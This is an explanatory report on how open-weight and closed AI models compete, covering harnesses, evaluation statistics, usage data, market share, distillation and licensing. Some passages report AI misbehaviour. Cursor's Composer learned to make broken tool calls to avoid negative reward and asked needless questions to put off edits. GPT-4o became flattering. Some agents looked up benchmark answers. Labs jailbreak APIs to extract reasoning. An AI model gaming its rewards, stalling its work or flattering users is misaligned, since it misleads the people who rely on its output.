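| Kimi K2.7 Code | Open | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Open | 35.9 | 6.2 |
| Human engineers (three specialised harnesses) | | 47.5 | 17.8 |

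Closed models did best, but GLM-5.2 achieved 83% of Sol's gain. Excluding the cost of running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the tasks, Sol's run cost over $500, GLM-5.2's less than $40, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's less than $1. At these prices, the cost of improving a harness is unlikely to keep small companies out, although doubling the budget improved the results for both models Huang and colleagues tried it with.

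Most of the improvement came from web search, because the original harness had no search tool and the evolvers built one. Search contributed about 13 of Sol's 16.6 points and nearly all of GLM-5.2's gain. Gains on office tasks were small. On general tasks, Sol and Qwen3.7-Max both beat the human-built harness, 59.4 to 56.3. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment once. They also chose tasks whose results depend on the harness, so gains on ordinary work would probably be smaller.

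Huang and colleagues also repeated the process with two other models doing the tasks. GLM-5.2 raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 15.3 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 13.8 and its own by 10.4. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest of the three, gained the most, contrary to Gundlach and colleagues' expectation. Starace had found the opposite pattern among some Claude models, so neither pattern looks like a general rule.

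A good harness can still improve a strong model. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested one of its automatically improved harnesses on Kimi K3. On unseen planning tasks, K3's score rose from 0.402 to 0.451, and its average step count fell from 23.3 to 10.1. The paper argues that such gains eventually run out and that developers should then train the weights. Open developers can do this with K3, but only OpenAI and Anthropic can fully train their closed models.

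### The Claude Code leak and control of access

On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had published Claude Code's source code by mistake. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that can be used to turn compressed code back into readable code (InfoQ, *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, 2026). Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026) reports that the leak exposed around 500,000 lines of code but no model weights. GitHub users made more than 40,000 copies before Anthropic took the code down, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

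Much of Claude Code was already visible to anyone who looked. An early version had leaked in February 2025. A month before the 2026 leak, *Peeking into Claude Code* (2026) published prompts and the definitions of 30 tools that a developer had extracted from the compressed program. Anthropic has to send this program to customers' computers, so it can't keep the harness secret as it does the weights.

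VentureBeat's *Claude Code’s source code appears to have leaked* (2026) called the leak a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property" and reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $19 billion that month. By August it was over $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic clearly didn't need to keep the harness secret to grow, though the leak may still have done some harm that was masked by fast-growing demand for coding agents.

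The value of the leaked Claude Code source to rivals depends partly on whether Claude was trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a leaked harness would be worth less to rivals if it were closely fitted to Claude, whose weights they lack, than if it helped every model. Open harnesses already match Claude Code on many coding tests, so rivals probably had little accuracy to gain. They may have learned more about caching and error handling.

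Anthropic has more control over the terms on which people use Claude. It limits the use of Claude subscriptions in other companies' harnesses, though developers can connect any harness to Claude through the API and pay by the token. In Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, Jiang says Anthropic wants to give any builder the tools to work with Claude. But the Pegatron developer's four weeks with Claude cost $8,785 at API prices, so a heavy user may choose Claude Code for the subscription even if another harness works just as well.

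This control doesn't depend on secret code, so the leak didn't weaken it. A developer of open weights has much less control. Moonshot could restrict its own subscriptions to Kimi Code, but a customer who preferred OpenCode could buy access to K3 from another host.

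## How private testing and usage data help, and what open tools offer

The company that controls a product like Claude Code can see how people use it, which helps the company judge whether a change improved the product. Providers combine this usage data with private tests. Open projects also have good testing software, but most have far fewer users to learn from.

### Testing one line of a system prompt

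In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Claude Opus 4.7, which was about to launch, wrote more than its predecessor, and this extra text helped on hard problems but used more tokens. The line was one of the three changes that made Claude Code worse that spring, although Anthropic had tested it for weeks.

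Testing starts offline, with prepared tasks and no real users. In a typical coding task from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent must fix a login fault, and automatic tests pass only if it succeeds. Engineers can compare an old prompt with a new one by running each several times on the same tasks, since results vary. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time.

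Some of the tasks are regression tests, which cover what the agent already does well. It should pass nearly all of them, so a lower score suggests that something broke. Other tasks are capability tests, which start out hard and show whether the agent is improving. Once the agent reliably solves one, engineers can move it to the regression tests.

Code can grade many tasks quickly and consistently, but it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Anthropic uses another model to grade qualities such as clarity, and checks its grades against the judgements of human experts. A change like the length limit needs both kinds of grading, because a unit test can't detect an explanation that is too short to be useful.

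Anthropic's staff also read transcripts, the full records of an agent's actions, because a failure may come from an error in the grader. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. Its score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed such errors and used a less restrictive harness. Donahue reported a score of 77.8% for the same model in Claude Code, so the change of harness probably accounts for about two-thirds of the increase and better grading for the rest.

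The length limit caused no drop in Anthropic's first tests, and the company released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

Anthropic plans to run broad tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt. Riskier changes will reach users gradually, with a soak period in which engineers watch for problems before a wider release. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff had been using different builds of Claude Code, so more of them will now use the public version. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning had also hidden a bug that kept deleting that reasoning. Anthropic later asked two models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7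 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

OpenAI tests updates to ChatGPT in similar stages, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After offline tests, experienced staff talk to the new model to see whether anything feels wrong. The model must also pass safety tests. For big launches, OpenAI describes these tests in public documents called system cards. Finally, OpenAI runs a small A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one.

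### How many tasks reveal a small drop

Suppose a new prompt lowers an agent's success rate from 70% to 68%. If engineers test each version on its own set of tasks, the number of tasks they need per version is

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions would appear different one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real drop of this size four times in five. The result is about 8,400 tasks per version. Detecting a drop of one point would take about 33,000.

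Engineers need fewer tasks if they run both versions on the same ones. Many tasks are easy or hard for both versions, and a paired test ignores those with the same result. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, accounts for this by subtracting a term from the square brackets:

2*ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two versions' results. If *ρ* is 0.5, about 4,200 shared tasks are enough. Typically, about 490 of them would pass only with the old prompt and 410 only with the new one. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives the probability of such an uneven split by chance alone. On data from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

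Most agent benchmarks are much smaller than this. Applying the formulas to a starting score of 70% gives the smallest drop that each could detect with 80% power:

| Test | Tasks | Using only overall scores | Using paired results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new team's first test suite | 50 | 27 points | 19 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 20 points | 14 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 8 points | 6 points |
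| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, no agent) | 12,032 | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |

The first row uses 50 tasks, the upper end of the 20 to 50 that Anthropic advises starting with, since early changes to an agent often have large effects. A mature product is harder to test. Even with paired results, SWE-bench Verified would detect a two-point drop only about one time in six. If the 3% drop from the length limit meant a fall from 70% to 67%, a paired test would need about 1,900 tasks to detect it reliably.

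Published comparisons have the same problem. The 60-task comparison in *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) can show a significant difference only if at least six tasks change result, all in the same direction, because five changes would all go the same way by chance more than 5% of the time. Six tasks is a difference of ten percentage points. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), one agent's success rate was 21.4% and another's was 9.5%, but a paired test on 70 prompts found no significant difference. Kotawala found that even MMLU-Pro had too few questions to distinguish four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten at 80% power.

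Running each task several times reduces some of the noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each set-up ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, engineers need about nine runs of each version to detect a two-point difference on those 500 tasks. The result may still be different on customers' tasks.

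Three runs are often too few to tell which of two systems is better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared combinations of coding agents and open-weight models. With three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

More runs can also be expensive. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports 27 independent attempts to have models improve a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games. Testing every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000. Even unlimited repeats would have lowered the smallest detectable average improvement only from about 6.5 points to 5.9, because results varied so much across the 27 attempts.

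### Trials on live traffic

A service that handles a million agent tasks a day can give the old version to one group of users and the new version to another, each with 1% of the traffic. Each version then handles 10,000 tasks in a day, more than the 8,400 needed to detect a two-point drop. An open project that records 200 tasks a day, split evenly between the two versions, would need 12 weeks.

Both would need longer in practice, because one user's tasks tend to succeed or fail together. If each user contributes 20 tasks and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, the number of tasks needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The large service would then need two to three days, and the small project about eight months.

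Real requests rarely come with an automatic grader, so providers have to infer success from what users do. Cursor measures how much of the code its agent writes is still in the user's codebase after fixed periods. It also has a model read users' replies, as Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness*. A user who asks for the next feature is probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error message probably is not. In one live trial, Cursor used a more expensive model to summarise long conversations, but dropped the idea because quality barely changed.

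Live trials can also measure small improvements. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that an updated version of Cursor's Composer 1.5 model increased the share of edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. They don't report the number of users or the margin of error, so outsiders can't judge how precise these figures are.

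Companies can also build offline tests from usage data. Cursor's private test suite, CursorBench, pairs requests from its own engineers' sessions with the code they eventually saved. These requests are shorter and vaguer than most public benchmark tasks. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that CursorBench rankings match the company's live results better than public rankings do. But Cursor's engineers may work differently from its customers. Jain also notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce official solutions from memory and that nearly 60% of the unsolved problems had faulty tests.

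Cursor also trains its models on users' responses. It trained a model for Tab, its code-completion tool, on which suggestions users accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For Composer, Cursor can collect responses, update the model, check it on CursorBench and release the new version in about five hours.

This advantage comes from running a popular product and doesn't require a closed model. Cursor built Composer on an open base model, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Outsiders can copy the training method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified version of Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The modified version records a success if the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion and a failure if the user does something else or waits ten seconds.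 But an open project still needs many users who agree to share this data. Developers of open-weight models also learn little from customers who run the models on other companies' servers.

### When usage data misleads

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so eager to please that it encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited the flattery.

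The same preference for agreeable answers may have made the A/B test misleading. Users in the test seemed to like the new model, and the offline tests looked good, though none specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, finishing by 25 April. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since said this kind of problem can block a launch even when the A/B test looks good.

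Models can also learn to exploit usage data. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Later, Composer began asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

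Few users give explicit feedback, and those who do tend to report severe problems. Users' behaviour can also be hard to interpret. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, users complained, but most kept the new default, so they would have looked satisfied from their settings alone.

Users also want different things, and an average can hide this. Suppose a change raises success from 70% to 74% for four-fifths of users but lowers it to 58% for the rest. The average rises to 70.8%, so the change would win an A/B test that measures only the average. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that no single default could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

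Privacy rules limit what companies can do with this data. EU law, for example, requires a legal basis for using personal data. Anthropic wrote in its account of the 2025 serving bugs that its privacy controls restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to find. Customers can examine their own records without this restriction. InfoQ reports that one Claude Code user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and published the results.

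### Open testing software

Open projects have much of the software they need for offline tests. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness runs language models on standard sets of questions. On multiple-choice tests, it can compare the probabilities a model gives to each answer. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, can also test agents. A developer supplies the tasks, a method for attempting them and a grader. Inspect then runs the agent in an isolated environment and records what it does.

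Harbor, from the developers of Terminal-Bench, runs agents in containers, which are isolated computer environments. It works with Claude Code, Codex and other harnesses, and can spread thousands of attempts across rented machines. Terminal-Bench (2025) introduced it in November 2025 alongside version 2.0 of the benchmark. The project is still active, and Shaw (2026) released *harbor 0.27.0* on 21 November 2026.

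Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard has its own open-source testing software, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per attempt. At this price, running two versions on the same 4,200 tasks would cost about $15,000, so finding enough good tasks may be harder than paying for the test.

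Higher spending often brought little benefit. Extra reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run scored at least as well as the most expensive one. In one pair of web-browsing tests, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 to run and GPT-5, with a different harness, cost $171, but their scores differed by only two points.

Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search the agents' transcripts for problems that the scores didn't reveal. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. On three benchmarks, about 40% of failed attempts had run into an obstacle such as a missing file or a crashing browser. The team also found that one harness contained examples from the test, so they had to discard the results of runs they had already paid for.

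Public leaderboards, like private test suites, need constant work. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site now lists 26,597 attempts, but the team has stopped adding new models. The team also considers CORE-Bench solved after Claude Opus 4.5's improved results.

### The same task for training and testing

According to Harbor's *Motivation*, developers soon also used Terminal-Bench to improve prompts and to train models by reinforcement learning. Each task includes instructions, a working environment and a grader, which together also make a reinforcement learning environment. If a model solves a task in five of eight attempts, a tester records a score of 62.5%, and a developer training the model can use the same eight results as rewards.

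Prime Intellect's Environments Hub is a public collection of such environments. Cloutier and colleagues used the Hub and testing software from Prime-RL, the company's training framework, to run most of the tests in their comparison of open and closed models. Developers can train models on the same kinds of tasks, so anyone who builds a useful test may also help open models improve.

Once a model has trained on a task, or on close imitations of it, its score on that task no longer fairly measures how well it does on new work. A developer can avoid this by keeping some tasks out of training, but a public hub can't stop others from training on the tasks it publishes. This helps explain why companies still keep private tests even though good open tools exist.

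The best environments may not be public. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) writes that leading American labs pay very large sums for new environments, while labs a little behind them, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. He expects open models to keep up on tasks that environments can imitate, but is less optimistic about newer areas such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data is more private than public code on GitHub.

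### What open weights allow researchers to do

Open weights are a large advantage for researchers outside the company that made the model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that closed models are "generally unsuitable" for research that evaluates models, compares them or explains how they work.

A provider can change or retire a closed model. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. A researcher who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can run the same version years later.

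Researchers also can't separate a closed model from the hidden instructions, filters and other software around it. If two services give different answers, the cause may be the models or only the software around them. With open weights, a researcher can run the model alone or add each component separately.

Closed services also provide too little information for some experiments. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten a pillow and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. A model with some grasp of the physical world should assign a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water" as the stuffing. Researchers can test this by comparing the two probabilities, but closed services generally don't let them choose which words to compare. Open weights allow this comparison and also let researchers examine the model's internal calculations.

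| Research aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some AI system can do a task | Suitable | Suitable |
| Evaluate or compare models | Suitable only in principle | Suitable |
| Study a model's internal calculations | Unsuitable | Sometimes suitable, but may also need training data or code |

Michaelov and colleagues make exceptions for research on how people use commercial products, and for work whose results others can check, such as mathematical proofs. Their case is weaker for customers choosing between whole products. Some providers let customers request a particular version of a model, as Cloutier and colleagues did, but this doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving software changed Claude's answers without any change to its weights.

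Open weights alone don't guarantee repeatable results. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on their own vLLM server at temperature 0, where the engine should always choose the most likely token. The model's scores in one harness still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs. Small rounding differences can change one token, and an agent may then take a different path through the task. Researchers who need exact repeats must also control the inference engine and hardware, which they can do with open weights but not with a closed service.

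Anthropic and OpenAI can do the same with their own models, since they have the weights, the serving software and the old versions. Researchers everywhere can get this access when a model's weights are open.

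## Whether money, compute and copying will keep the gap open

A popular product brings in money as well as data. A hosted provider can spend that money on chips, staff and research, which improve the service and attract more customers. If nothing interrupted this loop, the largest providers would pull further ahead every year. Open-weight developers earn far less, yet their best models have stayed within months of the closed ones.

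### From revenue to chips and research

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $19 billion in March 2026 to over $65 billion by August. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's had exceeded $200 million, according to its financial adviser. Even Anthropic's March figure was about 95 times that.

Providers have to cover the cost of serving customers before they can spend revenue on research. Anthropic expected a gross margin of about 40% for 2025. If it kept that margin, $65 billion in annual revenue would leave $26 billion for research, training and everything else. The same margin would leave Moonshot $80 million. But Moonshot raised 25 times that amount, $2 billion, in May at a valuation of over $20 billion. So its investors, who include Alibaba and Tencent, probably pay for most of its research. A developer in this position can keep up without many customers for as long as investors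 are willing to fund it.

Companies also have to be able to spend their money on chips, and American export restrictions make that harder for Chinese ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has worked on Ai2's open Olmo models, discussed this with Florian Brand of Prime Intellect in *Open models recap* in July. They say Chinese developers have much more computing capacity than they had for their previous models. Lambert and Brand had no figures for the total, but they attribute the increase to smuggled chips, chips used in other countries such as Malaysia, and a growing supply of Chinese-made ones. The developer of LongCat, a Chinese model, says it trained the latest version entirely on domestic chips.

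Serving customers also takes chips away from research. Suppose a closed provider has 100,000 chips and needs 60,000 to serve its users, while an open developer has 30,000 and needs 5,000. The closed provider has 3.3 times as many chips but only 1.6 times as many left for research. Lambert and Brand think a similar effect helps the Chinese laboratories, which have far fewer users to serve than ChatGPT's billion. Lambert adds that business customers also take up researchers' attention.

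Customers supply data in return, and Meta now offers a discount for it. Tunguz calculates that a company sending a billion tokens a day through Meta's API pays $491,573 a year if it keeps its data private, but only $37,677 if it shares the data. He takes the difference, $1.24 per million tokens, as the value Meta puts on the data. Some of it may be a discount to win customers from rivals. A company that gives up 92% of its API revenue needs another source of income, and few third-party hosts have one.

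The loop therefore works, but it has affected the models less than many people expected. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, wrote that experts had expected the big American laboratories' resources to give them a growing lead, but that the gap had held at about six months. He suggests that the relation between computing power and performance may explain this. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points to a score, a laboratory with ten times as much as its rival stays that many points ahead, whether the two have 10 and 1 units or 1,000 and 100.

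### Why most spending went to closed models

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied how buyers choose when they are free to use either open or closed models. They combined price and usage data from OpenRouter, a request-routing service, with benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena.

Closed models handled 80% of the tokens and received more than 95% of the spending. They cost about six times as much on average but scored only about 10% higher on key benchmarks, and open models caught up within three to six months. The price difference explains why the closed models' share of spending was higher than their share of tokens. If 80 tokens cost $6 each and 20 cost $1 each, closed models receive $480 of the $500 spent, or 96%.

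Nagle and Yue then simulated moving users from closed models to open ones wherever an available open model was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. The switch would have saved OpenRouter's customers $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of what they spent. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving would be $24.8 billion by Nagle and Yue's preferred method, and between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion across all their methods.

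They also calculated that if the people already using open models had switched to closed ones, the loss across the market would have been between $350 million and $1.23 billion. By this measure, open models had so far delivered only a small part of their potential savings.

The market-wide figures are much less certain than the OpenRouter ones. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and Nagle and Yue's three estimates of the market's size range from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion. Their data also leave out chatbot subscriptions, customised models and models that people run on their own machines.

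Nagle and Yue describe the $24.8 billion as the implicit value that buyers place on factors other than price and benchmark scores, such as brand trust, the trouble of switching and reluctance to use foreign models, so it would also be a mistake to treat it as money wasted. They can't separate these reasons. Some of the value may be quality that public benchmarks miss, since open models trail by longer on private tests than on public ones. Buyers may also have had reason to worry about faulty tool calls and missing API features at open models' hosts.

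### Open models' growing share of tokens

Open models' share of OpenRouter has risen sharply since that study. They handled about a third of tokens in late 2025, according to NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's report, and the seven most-used models in 2026 all had open weights. A more recent count in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts their share at 69.1%.

Chinese developers account for most of the increase, though estimates of its timing differ. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight laboratories had more than half of the tokens it tracked by mid-April. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction in March to over half by July. Codesota counted only the nine largest vendors, which may explain some of the difference.

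A majority of tokens is not a majority of spending, because closed models' tokens cost more. Codesota notes that some vendors charge 10 to 30 times as much as others. With Tunguz's split of 69.1% to 30.9%, closed models' share of the money depends on the price difference:

| Price of a closed token relative to an open one | Closed models' share of spending |
|---|---|
| 6 times (Nagle and Yue's average) | 73% |
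| 10 times | 82% |
| 30 times | 93% |

Closed models probably still take most of the money spent on OpenRouter, but less than the 95% Nagle and Yue found, unless the price difference has widened a great deal. The growth of cheap models has also reduced OpenRouter's own revenue per token, which fell by about 60%, according to Asplund.

OpenRouter is a poor guide to how much the wider market uses open models, though it may be a good early sign of where the market is heading. Its customers can change models in minutes and compare prices every day. Dataconomy reports that programming grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to over 50% during 2025. Coding is where open models are closest to closed ones. Free promotions by developer tools such as Cline also raised the token count of one Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5. Tunguz acknowledges that open models are still only a fraction of all AI use.

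### Two views of closed providers' margins

Lambert expects integrated hosted services to keep winning customers who want to use AI without customizing it. Like Dario Amodei, he thinks open weights lack the shared improvement that makes open-source software cheap, so a model's developer bears almost all the cost. *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) concludes that open models save money for companies that do their own development, but that buyers who do little of it will "almost always" pay more, because closed services spread their costs over far more use.

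That "almost always" is hard to reconcile with Nagle and Yue's finding that open models are about 84% cheaper per token, since a customer can rent one from a host without doing any development. Lambert's claim is more convincing when applied to the full cost of a working product. A closed subscription comes with a harness, search and support, while a company that rents an open model may have to pay engineers to supply them.

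The opposing view is that AI models will become a commodity, like grain or steel, with prices close to the cost of production. In the best-known statement of this view, a 2023 memo, Luke Sernau warned that while Google and OpenAI competed with each other, open models had been "quietly eating our lunch". Nagle and Yue argue that because anyone can host an open model, hosts compete until customers pay for little more than computing power. Once that model is as good as a closed one, the closed provider has to cut its price or find something else to sell.

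Brand's version of this view is compatible with Lambert's. Brand thinks abilities just below the frontier are becoming a commodity, but that closed providers will dominate the hardest work, such as finding new drugs, for a long time. Lambert writes that a task becomes far cheaper once an open model can do it, but that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

What closed providers can earn then depends on how much customers spend on tasks that only the newest models can do. For example, a customer might pay a closed provider $100 a month, including $40 for such tasks. If the other work moves to an open model at a sixth of the price, the closed provider keeps $40 and the open model's host gets $10. The closed provider loses 60% of its revenue from this customer but still receives 80% of what the customer now spends.

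Some customers already divide their work like this. Fortune reports that DoorDash gives what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. Brand finds Kimi K3's code simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's models, but he has Codex check it because Codex finds unusual cases that K3 misses.

The price differences give customers a strong reason to do this. In July 2026, according to Fortune, a million output tokens cost $50 with Claude Fable, $15 with Kimi K3, $4.40 with GLM-5.2 and $0.87 with DeepSeek V4. A customer whose task any of the four could do would pay 57 times as much for Fable as for V4. But the open models' prices also differ by a factor of 17, and DeepSeek raised its prices in August, so open weights don't force every price down to the same low level.

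By August 2026, competition hadn't reduced Anthropic's revenue, which more than tripled in the five months when open models were taking over OpenRouter. This growth is good evidence against the simplest version of the commodity argument, but weaker evidence about margins, because a provider can grow quickly while cutting its prices or paying more for computing.

### How open developers save on research

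Developers learn from published papers and code, as the spread of DSpark showed, and from each other's staff. Lambert says it is accepted practice in Silicon Valley for researchers to discuss their models' latest technical secrets with friends at other companies. Chinese laboratories share more deliberately, through detailed technical reports and open releases.

This sharing matters because most of the cost of a new model lies in the experiments before the final training run. Lambert cites estimates from Ai2 and Epoch AI that research and development uses about 80% of the computing power, with wide margins of error. At that ratio, a laboratory working alone on a $100 million model would spend $80 million on experiments and $20 million on the final run. If it could skip half of the experiments because other companies had published the results, it would spend $60 million in total.

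In their July discussion, Lambert imagined a next-generation model that costs Anthropic $10 billion and Moonshot only $4 billion. By the same arithmetic, Moonshot would have to avoid three-quarters of the research to save that much through sharing alone. It could avoid less if wages and computing were also cheaper in China. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that the company also spent less because it was trying to catch up, which costs less than advancing the frontier. If the engineer is right, the saving would shrink as Moonshot approached the frontier, because it would have less left to learn from others.

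Closed laboratories can read the same reports, but Lambert thinks they benefit less because they are some months ahead and have often done the work already.

Sharing has limits even among open developers. Many companies take an open-source tool, improve it privately and sell the better version, while the public one falls behind. Lambert's main example is reinforcement learning for large mixture-of-experts models, for which he knew of no truly open recipe in May 2026. Developers also don't work from a common base model, because to build the best model they have to fit it to their own hardware, data and software.

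Chinese laboratories seem to have started buying outside training data and environments only recently. Lambert and Brand saw little sign of this during a visit in April, but by July they were hearing of new Chinese companies selling such data. Brand wasn't sure, though, how much to trust what laboratories had told them in the spring.

### How much distillation contributes

Distillation is the most disputed way of catching up. Many Americans accuse Chinese developers of using it to steal abilities from US companies' models, and Lambert and Brand describe talks in Washington about restricting Chinese models partly for that reason.

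The two don't deny that Chinese laboratories distil. They say the laboratories jailbreak the APIs of Claude and GPT, getting round the safeguards to extract the models' reasoning. Reasoning recorded together with tool calls makes excellent training material. The developer first trains its own model to imitate these records, which is called supervised fine-tuning and gets the model started on a new kind of task. A model can pick up the teacher model's habits at this stage, which is why some models call themselves Claude. Reinforcement learning then produces most of the model's strongest abilities.

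Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, disagrees with them about that last stage. He argues that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a developer can have the best closed models grade its own model's attempts. Lambert replies that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them through an API would be "insanely expensive" and probably too slow.

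The cost objection looks weaker than the one about speed. Suppose a run has 30 million attempts and each transcript is 50,000 tokens long. Having Claude Fable 5.2 read them all would cost $12 million at its current price of $8 per million input tokens, before paying for the grades. Moonshot could afford that from its $2 billion. But it would have to send Anthropic 1.5 trillion tokens without being noticed, and every training step would have to wait for the answers. Lambert also doubts that Claude would grade better than a smaller model built for the purpose.

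The evidence is better that imitation alone doesn't produce a leading model. Researchers have repeatedly tried stronger teachers for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert says the strongest model has not been the best teacher. One of the best public datasets of this kind still uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old open-weight model. Lambert isn't sure that Claude's reasoning would improve an Olmo model even if he had it.

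Lambert and Brand also point out that anyone can collect outputs from GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so if distillation were enough, many companies would have matched those models. At least one American company has openly used distillation. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines generated some of the early post-training data for its Inkling model with Kimi K2.5. Lambert calls Inkling's scores decent but below the frontier, although the Kimi data was only one part of its training.

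None of this gives a figure for how much time distillation saves. Lambert's estimates vary widely. In February 2026 he thought constant distillation probably accounted for a large part of open models' ability to keep up, but he expected it to matter less as reinforcement learning grew. In July he put the gain from distillation at a few months in a particular field. Brand doubts that anyone will publish a proper test, because a laboratory would have to reveal how it had extracted the data.

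Closed providers can prevent distillation by not selling access to a model. Brand expects them to do this more often with their most capable models, as Anthropic did with Mythos for cybersecurity. But a model that nobody outside the company can use brings in no API revenue to fund the next one.

### Licences that limit hosting

An open-weight developer gives away its model, and other companies earn money by hosting it. Moonshot responded to this problem by changing its licence.

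Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to a standard permissive licence, which was that very large commercial products had to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). The Kimi K3 licence, posted on Hugging Face, keeps a similar rule and adds one for companies that sell "Model as a Service". The term means giving customers access to the model, for example through an API, with real control over its inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in total over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

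| Use of Kimi K3 | Separate agreement needed? |
|---|---|
| A bank runs it for its own staff | No |
| A coding product offers it only inside its own harness | No |
| A router passes requests to another company's servers | No |
| A host with $2 million a month in revenue sells API access | Yes |
| A new host with $1 million a month in revenue sells API access | Not yet |

Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. The blog expects Moonshot to take a share of the hosts' revenue, which would raise the lowest price a host can charge. If Moonshot took 20%, a host whose costs came to $8 per million tokens would need to charge $10 to break even. Hosts would still compete with each other, but they would have to cover Moonshot's share as well as the cost of computing power.

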